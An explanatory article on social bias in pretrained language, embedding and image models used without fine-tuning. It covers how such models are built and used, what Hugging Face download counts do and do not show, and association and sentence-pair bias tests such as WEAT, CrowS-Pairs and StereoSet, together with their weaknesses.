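# Social bias in pretrained models used as downloaded

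## What does it mean to use a pretrained model as downloaded?

A pretrained model is a machine-learning model that a developer has trained on a large general dataset, mostly text or images from the internet, and released for others to use. Many users do not train the model further. They download it, or send requests to a copy on the developer's servers, and use it to finish sentences, search documents, sort photographs or sift job applications. In *Bias Out-of-the-Box*, Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021) studied the text generator GPT-2 without further training and at its default settings, because a non-expert would run it that way and "could unintentionally propagate bias". When a model is used like this, only the wording of the request and any software the user builds around the model come between what it learned from its training data and the task.

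### How developers make a model

Most current models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple computing units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. Training means giving the network examples, measuring its errors and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce those errors. A person who downloads a model gets essentially a file of weights and a description of how to arrange them. *How do Transformers work?*, a lesson from Hugging Face, which runs a large public library of models, calls such a file a checkpoint.

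In pretraining, the first stage of building a model, developers feed it billions or trillions of examples to produce a base model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts. Nobody has to label the examples for a language model, because the words it must predict are already in the text. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, learned by predicting each next word from the words before it. BERT, a Google model from 2018, learned by filling in blanks. The training procedure picked out 15% of the words in a passage, hid most of them, and had the model guess them from the words on both sides, according to Hugging Face's *BERT base model (uncased)*, the model card, or information sheet, that accompanies the download. Both methods reward a model for reproducing whatever patterns are in the text. If "nurse" follows "she is a" more often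 than it follows "he is a", the model can learn that pattern in the same way it learns that "Paris" follows "the capital of France is".

Pretraining is expensive, which is the main reason people reuse each other's models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole process of building a family of open language models at the Allen Institute for AI. Base training for the version with 32 billion weights took about 47 days, mostly on 1,024 high-end chips, and the first round of later training took about 9 more. The paper estimates the total cost at $2.75 million at rental prices.

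A base model continues text, so it may follow a quiz question with four more quiz questions instead of answering it. Post-training is the general training by which the developer turns a base model into an assistant. Typically the developer first trains the model on examples of good answers, then has people compare outputs and rewards the model for the kind they prefer. Fine-tuning is further training on examples of one task, such as several thousand film reviews marked as favourable or unfavourable. Usage varies, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts fine-tuning as a post-training technique. For questions of bias, it helps to distinguish the two by purpose, because a developer who trains a general assistant cannot know which task the user will give it.

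Prompting a model does not change its weights. A prompt is the text that a user gives the model. OpenAI's *Model optimization* advises users to state clearly what the output should be and to include a few examples of correct output. Including examples is called few-shot learning, although it doesn't change the weights either.

### Four uses that need no training

A shop owner types "This handmade mug is" into a writing tool that uses GPT-2 to continue the text. The model computes a probability for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Because each completion is drawn at random, a single one is weak evidence about bias. Kirk and colleagues collected 396,000 completions before drawing conclusions about the jobs GPT-2 gives to men and women.

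In search the model writes nothing. It turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the text, so that similar texts lie close together. The small model in Hugging Face's *all-MiniLM-L6-v2* maps a sentence or paragraph to 384 numbers. A help centre can store the embeddings of all its articles, and when a customer types "I can't get into my account", the software embeds the query and returns the nearest article, "Resetting your password", although the two share no word. The usual measure of nearness between two embeddings *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

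cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*b*ₙ) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

Here ‖*a*‖ is the length of *a*. The value is 1 when the lists point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The same technique fetches documents for chat assistants to draw on, a use listed in MathWorks' *Text Analytics Toolbox Model for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 Network*. Users see only the resulting order, so a bias in the embeddings would show up in who appears at the top of a list and who appears on page five.

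Image labelling works on the same principle, with a picture on one side of the comparison. OpenAI trained CLIP, a model of 2021, on pictures and their captions, so that a picture and its own caption receive similar embeddings. A family that wants to sort its holiday photographs writes down some labels ("beach", "birthday party", "receipt"), and the software scores each label against each picture. This is zero-shot classification: assigning labels that the model was never trained to assign, by comparing the input with a written description of each. As Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* notes, new categories need no additional training data. A formula called softmax then turns the scores *s* into shares:

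*p*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

In the example in Hugging Face's *Zero-Shot Image Classification*, one picture scores 0.664 for "cat", 0.329 for "dog" and 0.008 for "bird". The scores add up to one, apart from rounding, so some label scores highest even when none fits. Whoever writes the list of labels therefore has a good deal of influence over the result. OpenAI's *Model Card* for CLIP reports that when the model was given crime-related and animal labels for photographs of people, the results differed by race and gender, and the differences changed with the labels on the list.

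The fourth use is to ask an assistant for a decision. An office manager pastes two job applications into a chat window, describes the job, and asks whom to interview. Companies also build such requests into software. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners about AI agents, meaning assistants that carry out tasks in several steps. They found that 70% relied on prompting off-the-shelf models without adjusting any weights. Teams told them that prompts survive a change of model better than custom training does. The sample leans towards the researchers' own professional networks, and they warn against treating it as a fixed estimate of how common the practice is. OpenAI, a large supplier, is withdrawing its self-serve fine-tuning, which is the alternative to prompting alone. According to its *Deprecations*, the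 company closed the service to new customers in May 2026 and will accept no new training jobs from existing ones after January 6, 2027.

### Where the boundary lies

A model is used as downloaded if it is a general model and the user does no training for the task. This includes base models such as GPT-2, general embedding models and general assistants. The user may still write prompts, supply examples and choose labels. "Downloaded" applies only loosely to assistants, since 17 of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used closed models, whose weights stay with the developer.

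A classifier that somebody has trained for one task does not count as a pretrained model used as downloaded, even if the person running it trains nothing. Hugging Face's *BERT community* page offers the original fill-in-the-blank models alongside a version fine-tuned to answer questions. A bias in that version's answers could come from the original training data or from the second dataset used for fine-tuning. Training a separate classifier on BERT's embeddings, a use described in BERT's model card, does not count either. It leaves BERT's weights unchanged, but the user has still trained something for the task.

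General post-training makes "as downloaded" harder to define. An assistant has had a great deal of training since its base version, some of it meant to suppress offensive or discriminatory answers. Base models are also less raw than they were. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, mixed instructions and worked reasoning into the later part of Olmo 3's base training to prepare it for post-training. A result about GPT-2 therefore cannot be assumed to hold for an assistant or for a base model from 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also distinguishes a model such as GPT-5 from a system such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with web access and content processing, and a test through the chat window measures all of these together.

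For two of the best-known models, BERT and CLIP, use as downloaded also goes against the advice in their model cards. Hugging Face staff wrote in BERT's card that the model is "mostly intended to be fine-tuned". OpenAI was stricter with CLIP and put any deployed use, commercial or not, out of scope. Even for image search in a constrained setting, it asked for thorough testing with a fixed list of labels.

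### Bias and harm

Social bias is a systematic difference in how a model treats or depicts social groups that someone judges unfair. One can measure the difference, but judging it unfair requires a norm. People who measure the same difference can disagree about the norm, so a claim of bias is hard to assess unless its norm is stated. Suppose a model links secretarial work with women more often than with men. One person may think the model should treat the sexes alike, and another that it should match the actual workforce, in which case some imbalance would be accurate. Kirk and colleagues end by asking whether language models should reflect existing inequalities or correct for them, and leave the question open.

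Researchers commonly divide the harms into representational and allocational. Representational harm occurs when a model depicts a group badly, for instance by stereotyping it or attaching demeaning labels to it, and it counts as harm even without further consequences. Allocational harm occurs when a group receives less of something, such as job interviews, good care or prominence in search results. One kind can lead to the other. Kirk and colleagues point out that a model that keeps associating a group with a few occupations may shape expectations about who suits a job, and so affect hiring.

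A second distinction is between intrinsic and extrinsic bias. *How Far Can It Go?* (Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues, 2023) defines intrinsic bias as bias in the pretrained model itself, and extrinsic bias as bias in the models that people build on it for particular tasks. This definition assumes that fine-tuning comes in between. When a user runs the pretrained model directly, there is only one model, so the distinction has to depend on how bias is measured. Bias is intrinsic if it is measured inside the model or on artificial test sentences with no task attached, and extrinsic if it is measured in the results of a task. For example, to find extrinsic bias in hiring, a researcher can submit the same CV twice under different names and compare the decisions. A test like this, which changes only a signal of group membership, is called a paired audit. Bias transfer is the passing of a pretrained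 model's bias into the behaviour of a system built on it.

### A biased output in a few lines of code

In Hugging Face's *Bias and limitations*, a page of its free course on language models, the company shows newcomers how little it takes to bring out a stereotype. This program does the same test in slightly different code:

```python
from transformers import pipeline

fill = pipeline("fill-mask", model="bert-base-uncased")
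blank = fill.tokenizer.mask_token
for person in ["man", "woman"]:
    guesses = fill(f"This {person} works as a {blank}.")
    print([g["token_str"] for g in guesses])
```

The line that begins with "fill =" downloads BERT. The loop gives it two sentences that differ in one word and prints its top five predictions for the missing job. Hugging Face got lawyer, carpenter, doctor, waiter and mechanic for the man, and nurse, waitress, teacher, maid and prostitute for the woman. Google had trained BERT on English Wikipedia and about 11,000 unpublished books, which Hugging Face calls "apparently neutral data".

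This output is biased if the norm is that swapping "man" for "woman" should leave the list of jobs much the same. If the norm is that the list should mirror the workforce, "maid" might be acceptable, since most maids are women. Listing "prostitute" among the five most likely jobs for a woman violates both norms and is demeaning. The harm is representational and the bias is intrinsic, because nobody has lost a job as a result of these two sentences.

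The exact words are fragile, though. BERT's model card has the same test with the sentences in the past tense ("The man worked as a …"), and there lawyer and doctor drop out of the man's list. Hugging Face's *BERT base model (cased)*, the card for a sister version that distinguishes capital letters, has the past-tense test as well. These are the top five guesses on the two cards, with the probability of each:

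| Uncased, man | Uncased, woman | Cased, man | Cased, woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| carpenter 9.7% | nurse 22.0% | lawyer 4.8% | nurse 16.9% |
| waiter 5.2% | waitress 16.0% | waiter 3.7% | waitress 15.0% |
| barber 5.0% | maid 11.5% | cop 3.6% | maid 5.6% |
| mechanic 3.8% | prostitute 3.8% | detective 3.1% | housekeeper 4.8% |
| salesman 3.8% | cook 3.0% | doctor 2.7% | cook 3.0% |

The cased version again predicts "lawyer" for the man, and "prostitute" is no longer on the woman's list. In both versions, BERT concentrates its guesses about the woman in fewer occupations, mostly service and care, than its guesses about the man. The woman's five jobs take up 56% of the probability in the uncased model and 45% in the cased one, compared with 28% and 18% for the man's. The test itself also skews the results. The blank holds a single vocabulary item, so "truck driver" cannot appear, and the "a"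 before the blank makes "engineer" and "accountant" less likely.

Hugging Face tells its students that fine-tuning will not make this bias disappear, and both model cards state that the bias will affect every fine-tuned version. None of the three pages cites an experiment to support this claim. Tokpo and colleagues call it an intuitive assumption and found that the studies that tested it disagreed.

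## Which models are downloaded most, and does a download mean use?

Kirk and colleagues chose GPT-2 for their study of job stereotypes because it was so popular. Their premise was that the total harm from a biased model rises with its downloads. The same bias matters more in a model that thousands of companies run than in one that ten students try out. Researchers can therefore use download counts to decide which models to test first, but only if downloads rise and fall with use. Hugging Face counts a download whenever a computer requests a model's files from its servers, whether or not anyone then runs the model. *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, from the newsletter Interconnects, calls this count "a very noisy metric" but the best one available.

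### The leaders in 2026

The most downloaded model is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small embedding model that a help centre might use to search its articles. It had 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the report that Hugging Face published in August. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* also ranks it first in a July 9 snapshot of the 3,000 most-downloaded models, with 255.4 million downloads, or 9.1% of the sample's total. That count probably covers 30 days, the period for which Hugging Face shows public counts.

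Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded model family. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) cites the August report, which gives about 2.045 billion Hugging Face downloads in 2026 for Qwen, 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. So one small embedding model had about three quarters as many downloads as the entire Qwen family. Alibaba gives a higher figure for Qwen, more than 3 billion. Fortune (2026) reported this as a six-month total, but CCPIT and eWeek's *Alibaba's Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* (2026) both describe it as a cumulative count across all platforms.

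Old and small models lead the raw download counts. No model published in 2026 is among the 25 most-downloaded, and The AI Wire dates thirteen of the 25 to 2022. Among models whose developers declare a size, those with fewer than a billion weights have 83% of all-time downloads and those with more than 100 billion have 1%, according to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026*. This is partly because developers release far more small models. Hugging Face (2026), in its spring report, cites a comparison that adjusts for this by looking only at the ten leading models of each size. The typical model with 1 to 9 billion weights had only about four times the downloads of one above 100 billion.

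Most models on Hugging Face are rarely downloaded. According to The AI Wire, the site hosted 2.96 million public models in August, and 1.5% of them, or roughly 44,000, accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. A researcher who wanted to test every heavily downloaded model could therefore skip nearly all of the library but would still have tens of thousands of models to test.

### Cleaning the logs

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, tried to separate real use from automatic traffic. Several of them work at Hugging Face, and they used its internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025, which are more detailed than the public download counts. They cleaned the data in three steps.

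1. They counted at most one download of a model per user per day. The public figures include every repeat, and AI World, which publishes charts of Hugging Face data, notes that some users download a model again and again to push its number up.
2. They dropped every model with fewer than 200 downloads in total, on the grounds that hardly anyone except its developer was using it. This cut the number of models from 1.88 million to 851,000 but removed only 2.4% of the downloads.
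3. For their rankings, they counted a download only if it came within a year of the model's creation. They call this the rolling window filter.

The third step is there because models from before 2023 still had a disproportionate share of downloads after the first two. Longpre and colleagues attribute this to outdated software that keeps loading old models without any meaningful use. Their example is OPT-125M, a small language model that Meta released in 2022. vLLM, a program for running language models, has automatic tests that check the software as its code changes. The tests have to run some model, and a tiny one is quick. A test machine that starts empty has to download the model again each time, even though nobody is interested in the model's output.

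Suppose a test server downloads a model 40 times a day for three years, starting on the day the model is released. The raw count is 43,800. Counting only one download per day reduces it to 1,095. The 200-download floor changes nothing because the model is far above it. The one-year window reduces the count to 365. If the server had started when the model was two years old, the window would leave none.

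After the first two cleaning steps, about 2.2 billion downloads remained for all 851,000 models over five years. The raw count for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 alone in seven months of 2026 is 70% of that total. Traffic has grown since 2025, so cleaning cannot explain the whole difference, but raw and cleaned counts are clearly not interchangeable.

The ranking changes as well. These are the first six places on the two lists that Longpre and colleagues drew up with the one-year window, with each model's share of the downloads counted:

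| Place | All models, June 2020 to August 2025 | Models created August 2024 to August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | adetailer 2.9% | DeepSeek-R1 2.8% |
| 2 | bert-base-uncased 2.9% | stable-diffusion-v1-5 2.4% |
| 3 | yolo-world-mirror 2.4% | flux_text_encoders 1.2% |
| 4 | clip-vit-large-patch14 2.1% | Wan_2.1_ComfyUI_repackaged 1.2% |
| 5 | stable-diffusion-xl-base-1.0 1.4% | stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive 1.1% |
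| 6 | distilbert-base-uncased 1.1% | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, compressed 1.0% |

Neither all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which has the highest raw download count, nor GPT-2 is in the top ten of the all-time list or the recent list. BERT and CLIP are still near the top of the all-time list, as are detectors such as adetailer, which finds faces and hands in generated images so that other software can redraw them. DeepSeek-R1, a large language model, is first on the recent list, and most of the other models on it generate images or video or are components of software that does.

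### Does the one-year window remove too much?

The recent list includes only models uploaded recently, so it is not evidence that people have stopped using old models. It also includes old models that people have uploaded again. Copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, rank second and fifth, and a converted version of CLIP, a model from 2021, ranks ninth.

BERT has the opposite problem. Hugging Face has distributed it since 2019 and the logs begin in June 2020, so a strict one-year window should exclude nearly all of its downloads. Longpre and colleagues mention that Hugging Face did not record creation times before 2022. The filter probably starts BERT's year too late, in which case its second place reflects downloads from well after its release. For the same reason, some of the thirteen "2022" models in the August report may be older.

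More seriously, an automatic download can still lead to real use. A shop's search service might start a new server every morning, download all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and answer thousands of customers a day. In the logs, this looks much like a test server. Longpre and colleagues defend the cutoff by arguing that better or more efficient versions of a model usually appear well within a year. This argument is weak for embedding models, because a company that switches has to recompute the embeddings of all its stored documents, so it may well keep the old model.

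TheCUBE Research, an analyst firm, interprets the same kind of traffic in the opposite way, as a sign that companies have built small, stable models into their products, but it does not break down who is downloading them. The evidence on the other side is a single example, OPT-125M, which does not show how much of the traffic for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 comes from tests. The raw count very likely overstates the use of old models and the filtered count understates it, and the two counts differ widely.

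### Two figures that do not agree

In its spring report, Hugging Face attributes 49.6% of downloads to the top 200 models, or 0.01% of all models. Longpre and colleagues give the same percentage for a much larger group, the 2,875 different models that were among the 200 most downloaded in at least one of the 265 weeks in their data. On average, each of these models was in the weekly top 200 for about 18 weeks.

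The two texts share four authors, and the most likely explanation is that the spring report shortened "the top 200 of each week" to "the top 200". The paper's version is the one to use. Downloads are still highly concentrated, since 2,875 models are about 0.15% of the 1.88 million then available. A claim like the spring report's might be roughly right for raw counts in a single month, since the top 100 models in Friedman's snapshot had 53.4% of the downloads of the top 3,000.

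The second disagreement is about the share of models with few downloads. The spring report puts about half of all models below 200 lifetime downloads, which fits the 851,000 models that Longpre and colleagues found with at least 200. According to The AI Wire, the August report puts 85.6% below 200, which leaves only about 426,000 at or above it. A model's lifetime downloads cannot fall, so unless developers deleted several hundred thousand models with at least 200 downloads within a year, the two reports must be counting differently, and the change from half to 85.6% does not show a trend.

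The sample of 2,875 models is also good evidence of what kinds of model people download, because Longpre and colleagues paid trained annotators to record what each one does. Weighted by downloads, 33% of the models produce text embeddings, 18% produce image embeddings, 22% generate text and 19% generate images. About half of the downloads therefore went to models whose output most people never see directly, because it only determines the order of search results or the label on a photograph. Text completion, where Kirk and colleagues found GPT-2's stereotypes, falls under text generation, which accounts for less than a quarter of the downloads.

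### Likes and downloads

Hugging Face also lets users "like" a model, which at least requires a person to click. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, compared likes with downloads for 66,909 models, using Spearman's rank correlation. It puts the models in order twice, once by each measure, and compares their places:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *d*ᵢ² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *d*ᵢ is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings, and *n* is the number of models. The formula is exact when there are no ties. The value is 1 if the two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Wu and colleagues got 0.36, which they class as moderate because it is above a conventional threshold of 0.3. In practice the link is loose, because squaring 0.36 gives 0.13, which means that one ranking accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the other.

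The link between likes and downloads is loose partly because of the data. Wu and colleagues compared a model's likes since release with its downloads in the latest 30 days, so a model that was famous two years ago keeps its likes after people have stopped downloading it. They also excluded models that were less than 180 days old, were smaller than 300 mebibytes or had fewer than two likes, which removed over 97% of the 2.67 million models on the site.

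Only one model is among both the 25 most-downloaded and the 25 most-liked, according to The AI Wire. The heavily downloaded all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had 5,156 likes. Qwen3.8-27B, a language model that Alibaba released in August 2026, collected nearly 19,000 in less than three months, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026). Likes seem to depend on news about a model, and downloads on the software that people have built around it. Neither measures how many people a model affects, so likes cannot show whether raw or filtered download counts are more accurate.

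### Use that leaves no download

The largest omission from Hugging Face's download rankings is closed models, which people use through the developer's servers without downloading anything. Longpre and colleagues cite an estimate that closed models have 80% of usage and 95% of revenue. This fits the interviews by Pan and colleagues, in which most teams relied on closed models. The rankings can help a researcher choose among open models, but they are weak evidence of which model most people encounter in daily life.

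A model's download count also misses copies. A company can download a model once, store it on its own network and run it on hundreds of machines. Users also get models from other sites, such as China's ModelScope, or from people who repackage them. In the year to August 2025, lmstudio-community, which converts other developers' models into formats that run on ordinary computers, had the largest share of downloads of any account on the recent list, at 16.4%. According to The AI Wire, Qwen's own team had published 54 of the 28,531 conversions of Qwen models into one such format, GGUF. Conversion often involves quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory. Conversion requires no training for a task, so a person who runs a converted model is still using a pretrained model as downloaded, but a count of the official version alone misses that person. To account for this,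 Longpre and colleagues credit the downloads of every adapted version to the original model in some of their analyses.

The download count also doesn't measure how many people each copy affects. One copy may be used on a student's laptop and another in software that ranks job applicants for a large employer. A model with twice as many downloads as another therefore doesn't necessarily do twice the harm, even if the two are equally biased and every download is genuine.

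A download is logged the same way whether or not the user goes on to train the model. BERT's model card recommends fine-tuning, so many of its downloads probably went to projects that changed its weights, which makes its download count poor evidence of use without training. The count for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is better evidence, because its embeddings can be used for search without further training. Test servers no doubt inflate that count, but most people who use the model probably don't train it.

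## How is social bias measured in a model that has not been adapted?

A pretrained model may output an embedding, a probability, a passage of text, a label or a decision, and researchers use a different kind of bias test for each. An embedding is a list of numbers, and nobody can find a stereotype by looking at it, so tests for embeddings measure how close the embeddings of words for a group are to those of other words.

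### Association tests on word embeddings

The usual method comes from psychology. In the Implicit Association Test of 1998, people sort words into categories as quickly as they can. They are much faster at labelling flowers pleasant and insects unpleasant than the reverse, and psychologists take the difference in speed as a sign of how strongly people associate the ideas. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) replaced reaction time with cosine similarity to create the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT).

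The input is four lists of words. To test for a link between gender and careers, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues used eight male names (*X*), eight female names (*Y*), eight career words such as "salary" (*A*) and eight family words such as "wedding" (*B*). Each name *w* gets a score, its average similarity to the career words minus its average similarity to the family words:

*s*(*w*) = mean cos(*w*, *a*) − mean cos(*w*, *b*)

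The effect size *d* then compares the two groups of names:

*d* = (mean of *s* over *X* − mean of *s* over *Y*) / standard deviation of *s* over all the names

A positive *d* means that the male names lie closer to the career words, relative to the family words, than the female names do. Zero means no difference, and the maximum is 2. This is an example with two names on each side and invented similarities:

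| Name | Mean similarity to career words | Mean similarity to family words | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Paul | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Amy | 0.16 | 0.26 | −0.10 |
| Lisa | 0.20 | 0.22 | −0.02 |

The men average 0.08 and the women −0.06, a difference of 0.14. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.0806, so *d* is 1.74, close to the maximum. If all four scores were a tenth as large, *d* would still be 1.74, because the difference and the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor. The effect size therefore measures how cleanly the two groups separate, and a model can get a high value even when the similarities barely differ.

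A permutation test checks whether the result could be due to chance. The software regroups the names in every possible way and counts how often a regrouping gives a larger difference than the real one. Four names can be split into a first and second pair in only six ways, so even the most extreme result in the example would turn up by chance one time in six. A large effect size therefore doesn't guarantee a significant result, as Kurita and colleagues point out in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019). Eight names on each side would allow 12,870 splits.

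Caliskan-Islam and colleagues first tried WEAT on inoffensive associations. In GloVe, a set of word embeddings trained on web text, flowers were closer to pleasant words than insects were, with an effect size of 1.50. European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were, with an effect size of 1.41. In a related test on 50 occupations, a job's association with women correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of US workers in that job who were women. Association tests thus detect both prejudice and accurate statistics, and people need a norm from outside the test to tell them apart.

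WEAT also systematically overestimates bias, according to a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues cited in *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024). *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) explains that WEAT can confirm that a model contains a particular stereotype but cannot prove that it contains none, even when the score is low. Nobody can test every list of words, and the choice of list affects the result. When Caliskan-Islam and colleagues tested a second set of European American and African American names, the effect size was 1.50 with one list of pleasant and unpleasant words and 1.28 with another.

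### The same test on sentences and pictures

GloVe stores one embedding per word, but BERT computes a word's embedding based on the rest of the sentence, so a researcher has to put the word into a sentence first. May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, used sentences with as little content as possible, such as "This is Katie." and "Jamel is here." They applied the WEAT formula to the embeddings of whole sentences and named the method the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT).

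The results of May and colleagues cast doubt on the method. One test checked whether a model links men with mathematics and women with the arts. Another replaced mathematics with science, so one would expect similar results on both. On sentences, BERT showed a significant association for mathematics (*p* = 0.00001) but no significant one for science (*p* = 0.14). GPT, the predecessor of GPT-2, showed the reverse (*p* = 0.89 for mathematics and 0.0001 for science). May and colleagues concluded that the words on a list such as "science" may not form a coherent concept in these models, or that cosine similarity may be a poor measure for them. They also warned against treating a lack of significant results as a lack of bias.

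A researcher who had run only SEAT might have called BERT unbiased. With it, May and colleagues found almost no link in the large version of BERT between male or female names and career or family (*d* = 0.08, not significant). Yet smaller versions gave stereotyped answers when asked to fill in a woman's job. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because the model versions and the words differ.

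In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) investigated how much the choice of template sentence affects bias scores. They drew 20 random sets of ten professions and scored each set for gender bias with each template. If the templates added no meaning of their own, as their designers intended, they should all rank the 20 sets in roughly the same order. Many of the correlations between templates were very weak, and some were negative. Even "There is the …" and "The … is there", which use the same words, were slightly negatively correlated.

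Delobelle and colleagues also compared the words that BERT-like models predict for the blank in each template, using relative entropy, which is zero when two templates lead to identical predictions. Compared with the baseline "This is the …", the supposedly empty templates scored between 0.56 and 2.57, and two sentences about an engineer and a nurse scored 4.70 and 5.02. The empty templates therefore carry less content overall. But when the researchers counted only gendered words, one of the supposedly empty templates, "The … is a …", differed more from the baseline (0.83) than the sentence about a nurse with superior technical skills did (0.72).

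Testers must also choose which embedding to use. BERT produces one for each piece of a word and one for a marker that opens the input. May and colleagues used the marker's embedding, while Tan and Celis, in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019), used the tested word's. Delobelle and colleagues found that using the tested word's embedding made results more consistent across templates. Choosing an embedding is less of a problem with a dedicated embedding model such as all-MiniLM-L6-v2, because its users receive one embedding per text and that is the one to test, but testers still have to choose templates.

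*Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases* (Steed and Caliskan, 2020) keeps the formula but replaces each list of words with a set of images. Its Image Embedding Association Test (iEAT) has 15 tests modelled on human ones, and the two image models examined reproduced the human bias in eight. Steed and Caliskan attribute the other seven results to small image sets. The 15 tests use about 200 images in total, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). Steed and Caliskan stress that a positive result shows only an association between those particular images. It applies to the groups themselves only if the images represent them well.

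*Privacy-preserving Object Detection* (2021) used an object-detection network with random weights as a control. The network had learned nothing, yet it showed significant "bias" in some categories, including tests that combined race and gender. The paper considers those intersectional results likely false positives. A plausible reason is that photographs in the same set share colours, poses or backgrounds, which even random weights preserve to some extent. Anyone who runs iEAT would do well to test an untrained copy of the model too. The result can also depend on which layer of the network the embedding comes from, and *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers* (2023) notes that the right layer varies with the model and its training method.

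Researchers still use association tests despite these problems. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) applies them to models like CLIP, which represent text and images in the same space, and tests combinations of the two. *I-CARE* (2026) uses iEAT to compare a text-to-image model before and after "unlearning", a procedure that removes something the model has learned. This use is relatively safe because any flaw in the test that affects both versions equally cancels out.

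### Which of two sentences is more probable?

Researchers can also infer a language model's preferences from the probabilities it assigns to words, without using its embeddings. For *CrowS-Pairs*, Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) paid US crowdworkers to write pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention. *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures* (2023) gives the example "Women don't know how to drive" and "Men don't know how to drive". The 1,508 pairs in *CrowS-Pairs* cover nine kinds of bias, including race, religion, age and disability.

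It would be unfair to compare the probabilities of the whole sentences, because a model may prefer "John" to "Shaniqua" just because the name is more common. Nangia and colleagues therefore score only the words that the two sentences share. They hide one shared word *u* at a time, have the model predict it from the rest of the sentence, and add up the logarithms of the probabilities:

score(sentence) = Σ log *P*(*u* | all the other words in the sentence)

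In the driving example, the model scores the words "don't know how to drive" once after "Women" and once after "Men". A higher score after "Women" counts as favoring the stereotype. The final result is the percentage of pairs in which the stereotypical sentence gets the higher score, and Nangia and colleagues regard 50% as ideal.

A tiny preference counts as much toward the percentage as a strong one. The percentage is also imprecise for the smaller categories. Only 60 pairs concern disability, and a model that chose at random would score between 37% and 63% on them 95% of the time. For all 1,508 pairs, the range is 47% to 53%.

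The scoring rule needs a model that uses the words on both sides of a blank, as BERT does. GPT-2 and most current assistants predict from left to right, and Nangia and colleagues knew of no practical way to compute the score for such models. People still apply the dataset to them. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) lists ordinary log-probability scoring as an option but notes that newer models may need adaptations. If that scoring adds up the log-probabilities of all the words, the score again depends on how common the names are, which the original rule was supposed to prevent.

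*StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2021) collects 16,995 items about gender, profession, race and religion. Each item keeps the group fixed and varies the description, with a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and a meaningless option. For "Girls tend to be more … than boys", the options are "soft", "determined" and "fish". In half of the items the options are words that fill a blank, and in the other half they are sentences that might come next.

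From the model's choices, Nadeem and colleagues compute two percentages. The language modelling score (*lms*) is how often the model prefers a meaningful option to the meaningless one, ideally 100. The stereotype score (*ss*) is how often it prefers the stereotype to the anti-stereotype, ideally 50. They include the first because a model that chooses at random has a perfect stereotype score and is useless. A combined score, *icat*, rewards both:

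*icat* = *lms* × min(*ss*, 100 − *ss*) / 50

A model with an *lms* of 90 and an *ss* of 60 gets an *icat* score of 90 × 40 / 50 = 72. A model with an *lms* of 72 and no preference for stereotypes (an *ss* of 50) also gets 72. Someone who runs a children's website and someone who wants a spelling aid would probably choose differently between these models, so anyone who reports *icat* should also report *lms* and *ss*.

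Nangia and colleagues object that StereoSet compares the probabilities of the words that change, so a word can score higher just because it is common. Nadeem and colleagues point out that CrowS-Pairs tests only single sentences and is much smaller than StereoSet.

### Flawed test items

The quality of the sentences is a more basic problem. Blodgett and colleagues reviewed both datasets in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021) and, according to *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures*, judged only 3% of the CrowS-Pairs items admissible. Nangia and colleagues had reported validation rates of 80% for CrowS-Pairs, their own dataset, and 62% for StereoSet. The figures are so far apart because the two teams applied different standards. To keep a pair, Nangia and colleagues required three of six people to agree that it contained a stereotype and that its two sentences differed only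 in the group named. One of the six was the pair's writer, so two of the five outside judges were enough.

Some of the examples that Nangia and colleagues printed to introduce the dataset are flawed. One pair contrasts people from the Middle East with people "from the Canada". A model that has learned English grammar will give "the" a low probability before "Canada". Because "the" is one of the shared words, this makes the model appear to prefer the stereotype about the Middle East. Another pair contrasts "mentally ill people" with "white people", so a difference in score might reflect race, disability or both.

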